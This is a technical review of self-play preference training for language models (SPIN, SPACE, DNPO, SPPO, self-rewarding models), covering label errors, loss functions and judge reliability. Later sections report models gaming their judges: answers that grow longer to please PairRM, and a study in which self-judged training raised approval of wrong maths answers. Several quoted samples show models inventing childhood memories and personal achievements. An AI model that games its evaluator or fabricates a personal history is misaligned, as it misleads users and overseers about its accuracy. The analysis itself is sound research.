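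This fits the argument that a model whose responses are still worse on average than those in its dataset improves by moving closer to them, even when many individual labels are wrong. Some labels also stay correct for longer than one might expect. One of Chen and colleagues' prompts asks how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with growth nearby. The dataset's response says it has no access to current data and suggests official sources. At iteration 2, the model opens with a similar disclaimer, then quotes growth forecasts of 2.3% and 2.8% and attributes them to a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC. The figures may well be invented, like the commuting percentages for Southampton, so labeling that response as rejected seems correct even in a fourth round of training.

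Benchmarks are also poorly suited to detecting the damage that wrong labels do, because most of the tests ask the model to pick one of several given answers, whereas the blouse prompt and its refusal concern how the model writes. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score the samples themselves, and the average for SPIN's samples fell from 82.66 to 79.2 out of 100 over the rounds. One prompt asks the model to reflect on a time when it created a masterpiece that others praised. The SPIN-trained model replies that it lacks the ability to create a masterpiece or to be praised, then describes in general terms what masterpieces are like. Responses in the dataset tend to refuse such prompts in the same way, and the model may well have learned to do so from pairs like the one about the blouse.

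Whether a short answer is worse depends on the prompt. One prompt asks for a description of the wooden box that a wine comes in, but describes the box only as stylish. The SPIN-trained model says it doesn't have the details. The model that Yang and colleagues trained with relabelling and noise gives the dimensions in inches and centimetres and describes a hinged lid and a felt lining, none of which the prompt mentions. They list this among their examples of the newer method's better answers, but a reader about to buy the wine might prefer the SPIN-trained model's answer. So part of the fall in scores may come from GPT-4o-mini marking down short, honest answers.

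### An objective that goes flat

Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's instability to its loss, which depends only on the difference between two log ratios. If the model's sample $y'$ becomes identical to the dataset's response $y$, the two log ratios are equal and the loss on that pair is 0.69 whatever the parameters are. With no parameter setting better than another, they argue, training can drift or collapse. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* makes the same argument.

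Identical pairs do occur. One prompt in *SPACE* contains a news story about the singer Liam Payne and a question about which song he dedicated to his grandfather. The pretrained Mistral model answers with a numbered list of four songs. After three rounds of Wang and colleagues' method, the model's answer matches the dataset's word for word, a single sentence that names the right song. Under SPIN's loss, the model would learn nothing from such a pair.

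A pair whose loss is constant has a gradient of zero, so it leaves the parameters unchanged and cannot by itself make the model worse. Any decline must come from something else that changes the parameters, such as the other pairs in the dataset or the random order of training.

The argument has a second gap. It needs the two texts to be the same, but self-play at best makes the two distributions the same, and two draws from one distribution are usually different texts. In the earlier example, the demonstrators gave a poor answer 20% of the time, a fair one 70% and an excellent one 10%. Suppose the current model has exactly that mix, and $\lambda = 1$. If the new model moves ten percentage points from fair to poor, SPIN's average loss rises from 0.693 to 0.705. So the loss is at its lowest, not flat, when the model matches the data, as Chen and colleagues' first theorem requires. The objective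 is flat only if the model gives a single answer to each prompt and that answer is the dataset's, which can happen with short factual questions but hardly ever with a page of advice. Wang and colleagues' proof that their method stays at the data distribution once it gets there also infers equal texts from equal distributions.

A better reason to expect trouble in later rounds is that the dataset is finite. Theorems about the average loss cover all possible pairs, but a real round trains on only tens of thousands of them. Even if both texts in each pair come from the same distribution, the model can lower its loss by memorizing which one came from the dataset, and this would change it in arbitrary ways. Such overfitting would make the model drift after it has stopped improving. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this in the first round, where several extra passes through the same pairs left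 the scores roughly level. They did not test later rounds in this way.

The measurements that exist don't show samples closing in on the dataset either. Yang and colleagues compared SPIN's samples with the dataset's responses by word overlap and by embedding similarity:

| Similarity to the dataset's responses | After SFT | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.088 |
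| Embedding similarity | 0.788 | 0.769 | 0.764 | 0.778 | 0.736 |

On both measures the samples were closest to the dataset before self-play began. A flat objective can hardly explain the fall in that run, because the samples never came near the point where the loss would flatten. (Chen and colleagues did find that later answers became more concise and read more like the reference, but they were judging from examples.)

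### What SPACE changes

The remedy in *SPACE* takes its name from noise contrastive estimation, an older technique for learning a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. Here the dataset's responses are the real data and the model's samples are the noise. Let $r(u)$ be the log ratio for a response $u$, that is, $\log p_\theta(u\mid x)$ minus the logarithm of the previous model's probability for it. With one sample per dataset response, the loss is

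$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(y)) + \log\sigma(-r(y'))\big].$$

SPIN's loss depends only on how much larger $r(y)$ is than $r(y')$. The new loss scores each response separately, rewarding a high $r(y)$ and a low $r(y')$, so it can change even when the gap between them doesn't. For two identical texts it becomes $-\log\sigma(r)-\log\sigma(-r)$, which is 1.39 when $r=0$ and rises to 1.63 when $r$ is 1 or −1. Training on an identical pair therefore pushes $r$ toward 0 and holds the model in place, whereas under SPIN it has no effect.

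The separate scoring also prevents the displacement described for DPO, in which the chosen response loses probability along with the rejected one. Wang and colleagues tracked the average log ratio of the dataset's responses. During iteration 0, it fell under SPIN, and the margin widened only because the samples' log ratio fell faster. Under the new loss, it rose during iteration 0 and hovered around zero in iterations 1 and 2, which they interpret as the model exploring distributions near the best one it can find.

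They regard SPIN's falling log ratio as a sign that the model is losing its ability to write good responses. The timing doesn't support this very well, because they show the fall only for the first round, when SPIN's average score rose on both models. Showing that displacement causes a later decline would require measuring it in the rounds where scores fall.

SPACE does not address the labels. Its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the dataset's distribution, so it has the same ceiling as SPIN and SFT. Wang and colleagues may have run into this limit when they tested larger sample sizes on Mistral-7B. Using more samples per dataset response raised the average score after the first round but not after the third. With one, three and seven samples, the averages were 50.2, 51.3 and 51.1 after the first round, and all three were 51.8 after the third, although using seven samples nearly quadrupled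 the training time.

SPACE could be worse than SPIN for a model that writes better than its demonstrators. SPIN may accidentally lower the probability of a poor demonstration, which protects the model from learning to write it. SPACE explicitly raises the demonstration's probability in every pair, as an added SFT term does.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* addresses the supposed flatness differently. Its loss keeps the usual pair and adds a comparison between a sample from the latest model and one from the model before self-play, treating the newer sample as better. The older samples never change, so this comparison still provides some training signal even if the latest samples catch up with the dataset. It also labels samples by their source, which assumes that training has improved the model on every prompt. The method also drops the reference model from the loss, so training directly raises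 and lowers the model's probabilities.

In an ablation, the average score at iterations 1 to 4 was 42.6, 42.8, 43.2 and 43.5 with the extra comparison, and 39.5, 41.6, 41.6 and 41.8 without it. The comparison clearly helped, but the average without it levelled off and did not fall. The version without it depends entirely on the gap between the dataset's responses and the latest samples, so if a shrinking gap made training collapse, that version should have collapsed. Its GSM8K score did fluctuate, from 36.2% down to 29.9% and up to 41.7% before ending at 38.1%.

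### Samples that stop changing, and steps that go too far

Yang and colleagues' other explanation is stagnation. They observe that after the first round, the log-probabilities of the model's samples have almost the same distribution in each round as in the one before, while those of the dataset's responses remain far from them. They argue that this wide gap makes the loss small from the start, so the gradient is weak and the model changes little.

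As stated, this argument confuses the gap between the two texts' log-probabilities, which is wide, with the gap between their log ratios, which determines the loss. Each log ratio compares the current model with the previous one. At the start of every round the two models are the same, so both log ratios are zero and every pair's gradient has a weight of one half, however far apart the texts are. A corrected argument might be that, because the two texts are easy to tell apart, a small change in the parameters is enough to widen the margin on nearly all pairs at once. The loss would then drop towards zero early in the round, and the model would learn little from the rest of it. That would agree with the rapid collapse of the loss when researchers trained small models on pairs in which GPT-4o's response was always the chosen one.

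Stagnation in this sense should lead to a plateau, which is a fair description of Yang and colleagues' Llama run (51.6, 51.9, 51.8, 51.7). Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that training longer on the first round's samples stopped helping, and that a second round with fresh samples did better than any number of extra passes. If later samples barely differ from earlier ones, a later round is little more than an extra pass, and scores should stop rising. It is harder to explain a fall in scores this way.

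The unbounded reward that Li and colleagues criticise in SPIN could be the missing part of the explanation. Each new round resets every margin to zero, so if the samples have hardly changed, training pushes the model just as hard in the same direction again. Nothing in the loss marks the point where the model has gone far enough. In Chen and colleagues' formula for an ideal round, the model also overshoots the dataset's distribution when $\lambda$ is below one half. They write that a larger $\lambda$ makes training more stable as the model approaches the data.

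This would explain why the run with a reduced learning rate and a raised $\lambda$ kept its gains, while Yang and colleagues, who list $\lambda = 0.1$ throughout, saw both their scores and their samples' similarity to the dataset decline. It seems to me to explain the difference between those runs better than the other proposed causes do. But the runs also differ in the number of prompts, the number of passes and the starting model's scores, and nobody has varied $\lambda$ alone in the later rounds. The explanation fits the Nanjing group's reruns less well, because all three reached their best average only at iteration 2, and the falls after that differed from one paper to the next.

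One way to guard against overshooting is to make each round depend on more than the latest model. Alami and colleagues proposed this in 2024, in a study of regularized self-play. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the rejected samples come from a geometric mixture of earlier models' distributions. Yang and colleagues tested a simpler version on Zephyr-7B, drawing half of the samples from each of the two previous models. It averaged 57.4%, below the starting model and every round of plain SPIN in their own table. They don't break this figure down by round, so it is weak evidence against the idea, but it does show that mixing in older samples does not reliably solve the problem.

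### The dataset behind these runs

All six runs in the table of averages trained on UltraChat, and all four papers call its responses "human-annotated" or "expert-annotated", although OpenAI's Turbo models wrote them. So all the recorded rises and falls in scores come from small models that learned from a larger one.

The difference is visible in the responses that lose to the model's samples. One prompt asks for memories of childhood visits to a science museum. The dataset's response is "I don't have the capability to experience things or go to places," while the model's sample describes a life-sized solar system with planets that visitors could touch. Another prompt asks for a paraphrase of a sentence about fathers who show off at kickball, and the dataset's response only turns the request back into a question. A crowdworker would be unlikely to write either of these dataset responses.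 Human demonstrations have other faults, such as one-word answers, missing steps and typing errors, and the audits found many of these.

These experiments are limited evidence about human demonstrations because the models were copying answers from Turbo models. The evidence that wrong labels were not the main cause of the falls comes from a dataset whose responses were generally better than what a 7-billion-parameter model could write. With hurried human text and one of today's models, the share of wrong labels could be much higher, and they might become the main cause instead of doing the modest damage they did here. A late decline may also have nothing to do with a model surpassing its demonstrators, since the models in these runs had probably not surpassed the Turbo models.

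DITTO comes closest to self-play on human-written text, but it learns one person's style from a handful of their texts, so it can't show what happens when a model writes better than the crowdworkers behind a large general dataset. No Robots and Dolly would be natural datasets to try because people wrote their responses, but none of the runs in the table used them.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

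Most of the runs changed the labels, the loss and the randomness at once. A cleaner test would start several versions of the next round from a single model, as Yang and colleagues' ablation did, but would use human-written text and repeat each version.

One would take a model that beats the demonstrations on a substantial share of prompts, run self-play on a dataset such as No Robots until its scores stop rising, and keep that model. It would then write one sample for each of, say, 5,000 prompts. People would compare each sample with the demonstration without knowing which was which. All versions of the next round would use those same 5,000 pairs:

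1. SPIN's loss, with the demonstration always chosen.
2. SPIN's loss, with whichever response people preferred as chosen.
3. SPIN's loss, with people's choices, except that a random selection of labels is flipped so that the share of wrong labels equals that of the source labels.
4. The SPACE loss, with the demonstration always chosen.

Each version would run five times with different random seeds, which fix the order of training and other chance elements. If scores vary as much among the five repeats as among the four versions, the falls are mostly noise. If wrong labels cause the falls, scores should drop with source labels but hold steady with people's choices, and the SPACE loss shouldn't prevent the drop. The version with random flips would show whether wrong labels lower scores in general or only when the errors follow a pattern the model can learn, namely "prefer the text a person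 wrote". If the loss causes the falls, scores should be steadier with SPACE than with SPIN on the same source labels, and people's choices should make little difference.

Repeating the first version with $\lambda = 5.0$ would test for overshooting. The researchers should run the benchmarks and also have people read the models' answers to new prompts, because a model that has learned to refuse or to write two-line replies can keep most of its score on multiple-choice questions.

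Most of the cost would be the human comparisons. At four judgments per pair, three minutes per judgment and $16 an hour, 5,000 pairs would cost about $16,000. Wang and colleagues needed 3.2 hours on eight H100 GPUs to train one round on 50,000 pairs, so 25 rounds on a tenth of that data would take about eight hours on the same hardware.

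## Filtering or reversing pairs with a judge or reward model

Human comparisons cost about $16,000 for 5,000 pairs, which is too expensive to repeat after every round of self-play. Researchers who doubt that the demonstration is always better have therefore mostly used an LLM judge or a reward model to score both texts. When the sample from the model being trained scores higher, the developer drops the pair (filtering), swaps its labels (reversing) or gives it less weight. The best choice depends on how often the sample really is better and on what kind of mistakes the judge or reward model makes.

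### How many labels each choice gets wrong

Suppose the sample is better in 30 of 100 pairs, and the judge is right 80% of the time whichever text is better. In the 70 pairs where the demonstration is better, the judge picks the demonstration 56 times and wrongly picks the sample 14 times. In the other 30, it picks the sample 24 times and wrongly picks the demonstration 6 times.

If the developer ignores the judge, 30 of the 100 pairs have wrong labels. Reversing the 38 pairs in which the judge favours the sample reduces that to 20, but 14 of those reversals (37%) turn a correct label into a wrong one. Filtering drops the same 38 pairs and keeps 62, of which 6 (10%) have wrong labels.

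The next table repeats the calculation for other shares, with the same judge:

| Sample is better in | Wrong with source labels | Wrong after reversing | Wrong among reversed pairs | Kept by filtering | Wrong among kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 74% | 3% |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 37% | 62% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 38% | 37% |
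| 90% | 90% | 20% | 3% | 26% | 69% |

Reversing replaces the source label with the judge's verdict, so the share of wrong labels becomes the judge's error rate. This improves the labels only if the model's sample is better than the human demonstration more often than the judge is wrong, so reversing makes them worse when the model is weak and the judge is mediocre.

Filtering leaves a smaller share of wrong labels than reversing when the model's sample is better than the demonstration in less than half of the pairs, and a larger share when it is better in more than half. This threshold is the same however accurate the judge is. Filtering keeps only the pairs in which the judge favours the demonstration, and the more often the sample is better, the larger the share of those pairs that are the judge's mistakes.

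Filtering also discards data. At a 30% share, it leaves 56 correct labels from every 100 pairs, while reversing leaves 80. The difference hardly matters to a developer with plenty of prompts, but it matters to one adapting a model to a handful of someone's emails.

An accuracy of 80% is optimistic for open-ended writing. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the best LLM judge without a reference matched the human majority 66% of the time. If a judge is right that often, reversing pairs raises the share of wrong labels from 30% to 34%, whereas filtering lowers it to 18% and keeps 56% of the pairs.

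The developer doesn't know the true share either, and the judge's verdicts exaggerate it when it is small. GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of SPIN's samples as equal to or better than the dataset's responses. If that judge is right 80% of the time, and ties are ignored, the sample was really better in about 17% of pairs. Reversing the pairs where the judge preferred the sample would leave 20% of the labels wrong instead of 17%, and more than half of the reversals would be mistakes. Removing those pairs instead would leave 5% of the remaining labels wrong, but would discard 30% of the data. Nobody has measured GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on these pairs, so these numbers are only illustrative, but relabelling could help little even when the judge rates 30% of samples as equal or better.

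### What the model learns from the corrected labels

Filtering and reversing also teach the model different things about human writing. In the earlier analysis of source labels, the model could reward the marks of human text (with weight $b$) and quality (with weight $a$). When the human text was always chosen but was worse in 30% of pairs, $b$ grew without limit while $a$ settled at 0.42.

Filtering raises $a$ to about 1.12, because quality agrees with the label in 90% of the remaining pairs. But the rule "prefer the human response" still predicts every label, so $b$ still grows without limit.

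Reversing pairs breaks that rule. Where the human text is better, the judge's labels favour it 4 to 1, so the margin settles at $b+a=\ln 4$. Where it is worse, they favour the other text 4 to 1, so $b-a=-\ln 4$. Solving the two equations gives $b=0$ and $a\approx 1.39$, so the model learns to reward quality regardless of who wrote the text.

This result depends on the judge having no bias toward human or model text. Suppose the judge is right 94% of the time when the sample is better and 74% of the time when the human text is better. If the sample is better in 30% of pairs, the judge's overall accuracy is still 80%. But the same calculation now gives $b\approx-0.85$, so the model learns to penalize the marks of human writing as such. Filtering with this judge keeps 54% of the pairs, and only 3% of those are wrong. A judge biased toward model text therefore leaves fewer wrong pairs after filtering,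 though it discards some good human answers. It makes reversing riskier, because reversing trains the model against those answers.

### Relabelling during self-play

Yang and colleagues use reversal in their replacement for SPIN, called DNPO. The relabelling works like this:

1. Run one ordinary round of SPIN as a warm-up, with source labels.
2. In every later round, sample a response to each prompt from the current model.
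3. Have GPT-4o-mini read the prompt with one response at a time and return a whole number from 0 to 100, without an explanation. Its instructions list relevance, clarity, accuracy and completeness.
4. If the model's response scores higher, mark it as chosen. Otherwise, including when the scores are equal, keep the dataset's response as chosen.
5. Train on the relabelled pairs with SPIN's loss, plus the noise described earlier.

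Scoring each text separately avoids the order effects of side-by-side judging. But the rule doesn't account for the size of the score difference, so it swaps the labels whether the scores are 85 and 84 or 95 and 20. A small random error in either score can reverse a close pair.

The full method raised Zephyr-7B's average on the six benchmarks from 58.7% to 61.2%, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama's from 51.4% to 52.8%. Relabelling without the noise gained at most one point in any round. These benchmarks have fixed answers, so the gains can't come from the judge's preferences.

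The other evidence is much less independent, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had also decided which texts the DNPO model should imitate. In the last round, it preferred the DNPO model's text in 57.5% of comparisons and the SPIN model's in 28.1%. Yang and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o score the texts, which guards against the quirks of one judge but not against preferences that language models share.

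They also report that the DNPO model's samples overlap more with the previous round's chosen texts. Some of those texts came from the model itself, so some of the extra overlap comes from how they set up the comparison.

### An invented childhood

Yang and colleagues give the question about childhood visits to a science museum as an example of the model's answer surpassing the dataset's. The dataset's answer is one line saying that the writer can't have such experiences. The model's answer describes experiences that a language model never had, including being "completely mesmerized", an electricity exhibit with circuits to try out, and a show about black holes, and then breaks off mid-sentence.

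The judge's instructions mention accuracy but don't cover claims about the writer's own life, and GPT-4o-mini has nothing to check those claims against. A fluent, detailed answer therefore beats a short, true one on relevance and completeness. Reversing the pair then trains the model to invent a biography instead of admitting that it has none.

The dataset's label may be wrong, though. The prompt reads like a school assignment, and someone who gives it to a chat assistant probably wants a sample essay. The best answer would explain that the model has no memories and then offer a sample in a student's voice. Neither text does this, so training on the pair would teach a bad habit whichever text is preferred. Filtering would avoid this by dropping the pair.

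The trained model picked up the habit. Its answer to the masterpiece prompt describes how it directed and choreographed a school production of *Spring Awakening*. The answer also describes staging the show in the round with the audience on three sides, though in-the-round staging has the audience on all sides. Yang and colleagues consider this answer better than the SPIN model's disclaimer.

Other reversals are plainly correct. On the kickball prompt, the dataset's response failed to paraphrase the sentence, while the model's sample explained what it meant. A judge that gets the easy cases right can still be systematically wrong about honesty, and its overall accuracy won't show it.

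Scoring instructions can push the verdict in either direction. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a five-point scale on which the fourth point requires a response "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". On that scale, the museum memoir should lose a point, as should many good human demonstrations, since a text that reads like a blog post can earn the third point but not the fourth. When the same model judged with another published scoring prompt, the share of response pairs it ranked in the same order as people fell from 65.1% to 26.6%.

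### The best and worst of three translations

Translation offers a better test of relabelling, since a judge can compare each text with its source. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, began by checking whether human reference translations deserve their status. They used FLORES-200, a respected multilingual dataset, with 2,009 sentences in each of ten directions between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. They had GPT-4 and ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, translate the same sentences. Two metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then scored every translation against the source sentence, without seeing the reference. The table gives the share of sentences on which each system outscored the human reference:

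| Direction | System | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | ALMA | 73% | 60% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 79% | 54% |
| From English | ALMA | 42% | 35% |
| From English | GPT-4 | 49% | 38% |

The metrics differ by up to 25 points on the same texts. For translation into English, XCOMET also gives GPT-4 a higher average score than ALMA, although GPT-4 beats the reference less often than ALMA does.

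Xu and colleagues illustrate the references' weakness with a Chinese sentence whose English reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." GPT-4 translated it as Martelly's fifth selection for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council, which follows the Chinese closely and spells out the abbreviation. But Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, so the sentence almost certainly refers to the fifth council formed under him. For FLORES, people translated English sentences into the other languages. The English reference is therefore the original, and the Chinese translation introduced the mistake.

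In the rows for translation into English, the human text is the English original, not a translation of the source. A metric that compares each text only with the source will give the original a lower score where the two differ, even if the original is right. The rows for translation from English are a fairer test of human translators, and there the human text won more often than not on both metrics. But if the metrics are right, always labeling the human text as better would still have been wrong on 35% to 49% of those sentences.

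To build training pairs, Xu and colleagues collected the human reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's translation for each source sentence. They averaged the two metrics' scores, marked the highest-scoring translation as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and discarded the middle one. Human references make up 17% to 27% of the texts in their breakdown by language pair, which presumably counts the chosen translations. The procedure gives the human reference no special status. GPT-4 is also much stronger than the model being trained, so any gain may partly come from its translations.

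Their loss drops the reference model from DPO and adds an SFT term on the chosen text:

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log p_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)+\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big].$$

Xu and colleagues trained ALMA on the same preference data with three different losses. These are the average KIWI-XXL scores on separate test sets:

| Translations | From English | Into English |
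|---|---|---|
| ALMA before this training | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| After SFT on the chosen texts | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| After DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| After contrastive preference optimization | 85.74 | 82.43 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 82.60 |
| Human reference | 83.47 | 80.10 |

All the methods used the same choice of best translations, but only one clearly improved the model in both translation directions, so correcting the labels was evidently not enough. Adding an SFT term to DPO also helped a good deal, which fits the earlier finding that such a term keeps the chosen text from losing probability. The term is safer here than in SPIN because the chosen text has the highest score.

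The quality of the rejected text mattered too. Xu and colleagues replaced the lowest-scoring translation with a copy of the best one in which they had randomly deleted words and swapped neighbouring ones. The KIWI-XXL score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13, most of the way back to the starting score. A model learns little from rejecting errors it would never make, so a filter that keeps only the pairs with the widest score gaps is probably keeping the least instructive ones.

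#### Better translations or higher scores

Because Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the training texts and to evaluate the result, they checked whether the model had merely learned to score well on those metrics. When they selected pairs with only one of the metrics, scores on the other rose by almost as much. Scores also rose on BLEURT, which comes from a different family of metrics.

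They also argue that the metrics must be hard to exploit, because SFT and DPO on the same data failed to raise them. This argument is weak because those methods barely improved the model in any way, and a loss that changes the model more could also lead it to exploit a metric more.

Their human evaluation is more convincing. Four bilingual speakers rated old and new translations of 400 Chinese sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which was which. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16. The new translation was better on 37.5% of the sentences, worse on 22.2% and equal on the rest. The improvement is real, but smaller than the averages might suggest. The speakers only compared two versions of a model, though, so nobody checked whether the metrics were right when they scored human references below model translations.

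*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) still trains on this loss, using pairs of translations made with and without the surrounding document.

### Checking answers with a program

For some tasks, a program can rank the texts. verl's *Recipe* (2025), from the documentation of an open reinforcement learning library, adapts SPIN to school maths problems. The current model writes several solutions to each problem, a fixed rule ranks them, and the better and worse solutions become the chosen and rejected texts. The library immediately updates the model with the DPO loss, and it can refresh the reference model at regular intervals.

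This recipe removes the human demonstrations from the pairs. If the rule compares final answers with a key, the key is the only human contribution used, and the human-written solutions are ignored. Following a suggestion by Chen and colleagues, verl presents the recipe as a way to exceed the performance limit set by a fixed dataset, but its documentation gives no scores to show that it does.

Such pairs also become scarce as the model improves. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, two attempts contain one right and one wrong answer with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p = 0.5$ and 18% when $p = 0.9$. In the remaining pairs, both attempts get the same score from the answer key.

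*FormulaSPIN* (2026) handles such ties by weighting them. It trains a model to write spreadsheet formulas from descriptions, and runs each sampled formula to check whether its result matches the reference formula's. If the results differ, the sample counts as a real error; otherwise it is correct, though it may be clumsy, for example because it adds five cells one by one. SPIN would reject both kinds equally, but *FormulaSPIN* gives the correct ones a weight between 0 and 0.25, which is near zero early on and higher once real errors have become rare.

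The low weight limits the harm from wrongly rejecting a good formula, but the method never reverses a pair. When the program finds that two formulas agree, the method assumes that the reference is better written. If the reference is wrong, the program marks a correct sample as an error, and the method trains the model against it.

### Letting people edit the better answer

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta had human annotators compare two model responses. They could then improve the one they preferred, either by rewriting parts of it or by prompting the model with feedback. Some prompts therefore have three ranked responses, with the edited one first, then the chosen one, then the rejected one.

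The procedure uses people for what they can still do better than the model. An annotator who couldn't have written the model's answer may still notice a wrong date in it. For the museum question, an editor could keep the essay and add a sentence explaining that it is a sample, which relabelling the two original texts could not achieve.

Marking the edited text as best still labels it by its source, since it assumes that every edit improves the response. This assumption is much safer than it is for a demonstration written from scratch, because the annotator has read the model's answer and tried to improve on it. But an edit may introduce a mistake, and people tend to overrate their own work, as McAleese and colleagues found with critiques. An edited response is also nearly identical to the original, and DPO is most likely to lower the probability of both responses in a pair when they are similar.

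### Training without demonstrations in the pairs

If a judge ranks everything anyway, a developer can drop the human text and compare the model's samples with one another. Yuan and colleagues did this with Llama 2 70B, and made the model its own judge. They started with two small sets from OpenAssistant, 3,200 human-written responses that people had ranked highest and 1,630 examples of how to score a response. After SFT on both, each round had four steps:

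1. Another model writes new prompts, using the human-written ones as examples.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response three times on the five-point scale, and the developer averages the scores.
4. The highest-scoring response becomes chosen and the lowest rejected, except that the developer discards pairs with equal scores. DPO then trains the next model.

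| | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The last row suggests that training on its own verdicts also made the model a slightly better judge, though the increase is three points on a small test set. GPT-4 judged the wins, and the responses more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues name length as a possible factor, and say they don't know whether their method rewards exploiting the judge. In a blind check of 50 prompts, the later models also beat the SFT model more often, but the researchers did the judging themselves.

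The gains mostly did not extend to mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

A separate reward model can take the judge's place. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (SPPO), Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, ignored the accompanying responses, and had the current model write five answers to each. PairRM, a model with only 0.4 billion parameters trained on human preferences, compared the five answers with one another. They then trained on the answers with the highest and lowest scores.

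SPPO's loss gives each answer its own target:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)} \;\to\; \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ p_{\theta_t}) - \tfrac12\right).$$

Here $\hat P$ is the answer's estimated win rate against the current model's answers, and $\eta$ sets how far a win should move the probability. An answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, and one that wins 70% should gain some. A near-tie therefore has almost no effect, whereas in DNPO it still decides the label. *S-SPPO* (2026) also adjusts the margin according to how similar in meaning the winner and loser are.

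Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, three rounds of SPPO raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 17.1% to 28.5%, after a correction for length. On the six Open LLM Leaderboard tests, the results look much more like SPIN's:

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.7 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 64.5 |
| IPO | 65.7 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| SPPO | 65.7 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.4 |

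(IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses.) Scores rise early or not at all, then fall by amounts similar to those in the SPIN reruns. These falls can't come from a rule that human text is always preferred, because no pair here contains a demonstration and a reward model compared every pair. The falls are also not inevitable, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained the same way improved in every round, from 68.4 to 70.3.

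*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives guarantees for a simpler setting, in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the model's own probability for it. This reward favours what the model already tends to write, so it helps only if the model's most common answer is good, as with low-temperature sampling.

### When the model learns the judge's mistakes

The arithmetic above treats the judge's accuracy as fixed. Training changes it, because the model learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, including what it wrongly scores highly. The IPO runs show a mild case of this over-optimization. PairRM rated every new IPO model above the previous one, and the last one above SPPO's last. Over the same rounds, IPO's responses grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters, and its length-corrected win rate according to GPT-4 fell from 23.8% to 20.1%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's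 bias towards long answers.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, deliberately produced a severe case. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the answer key, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning first, and used the answer key only for the audit. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

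The gap between the judge's approval and the truth has a simple formula. Let $A$ be the share of correct answers, $F$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $M$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{accepted} - \text{correct} = (1-A)F - AM \;\le\; 1-A.$$

Training raised $F$ from 65% to 91%. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it was large here and much smaller (9 points) when the model could reason and got 84% of its answers right.

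This is reassuring for a developer whose model has overtaken its demonstrators on questions with definite answers, because the model makes few mistakes for the judge to miss. It is much less reassuring for advice or essays, where mistakes include invented memories and there is no answer key.

Using more judges gave only limited protection against wrong answers. Zhou required judges from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) to accept an answer unanimously, and they still passed 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs. When Zhou used their joint verdict as the training reward, the model learned to produce answers that all three accepted, and a larger judge outside the group also accepted more of its wrong answers. In a control that trained with the answer key instead of the judge, the judge's approval did not rise.

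The judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before evaluating the model's, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute. Training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer didn't inflate approval, but it didn't raise accuracy either.

The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended responses to future work. The severe results also depend on suppressing the model's reasoning. In a rerun that let a Gemma model write longer answers, the inflation appeared in three of five runs.

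Other methods try to slow the drift instead. *RSPO* (2025) adds a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, because a small judge such as PairRM may be accurate only on text like that model's. Meta-Rewarding, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, keeps training the judge by having the model evaluate its own judgements, because the model may learn to exploit a judge that stops improving. Neither method adds new information from people during training.

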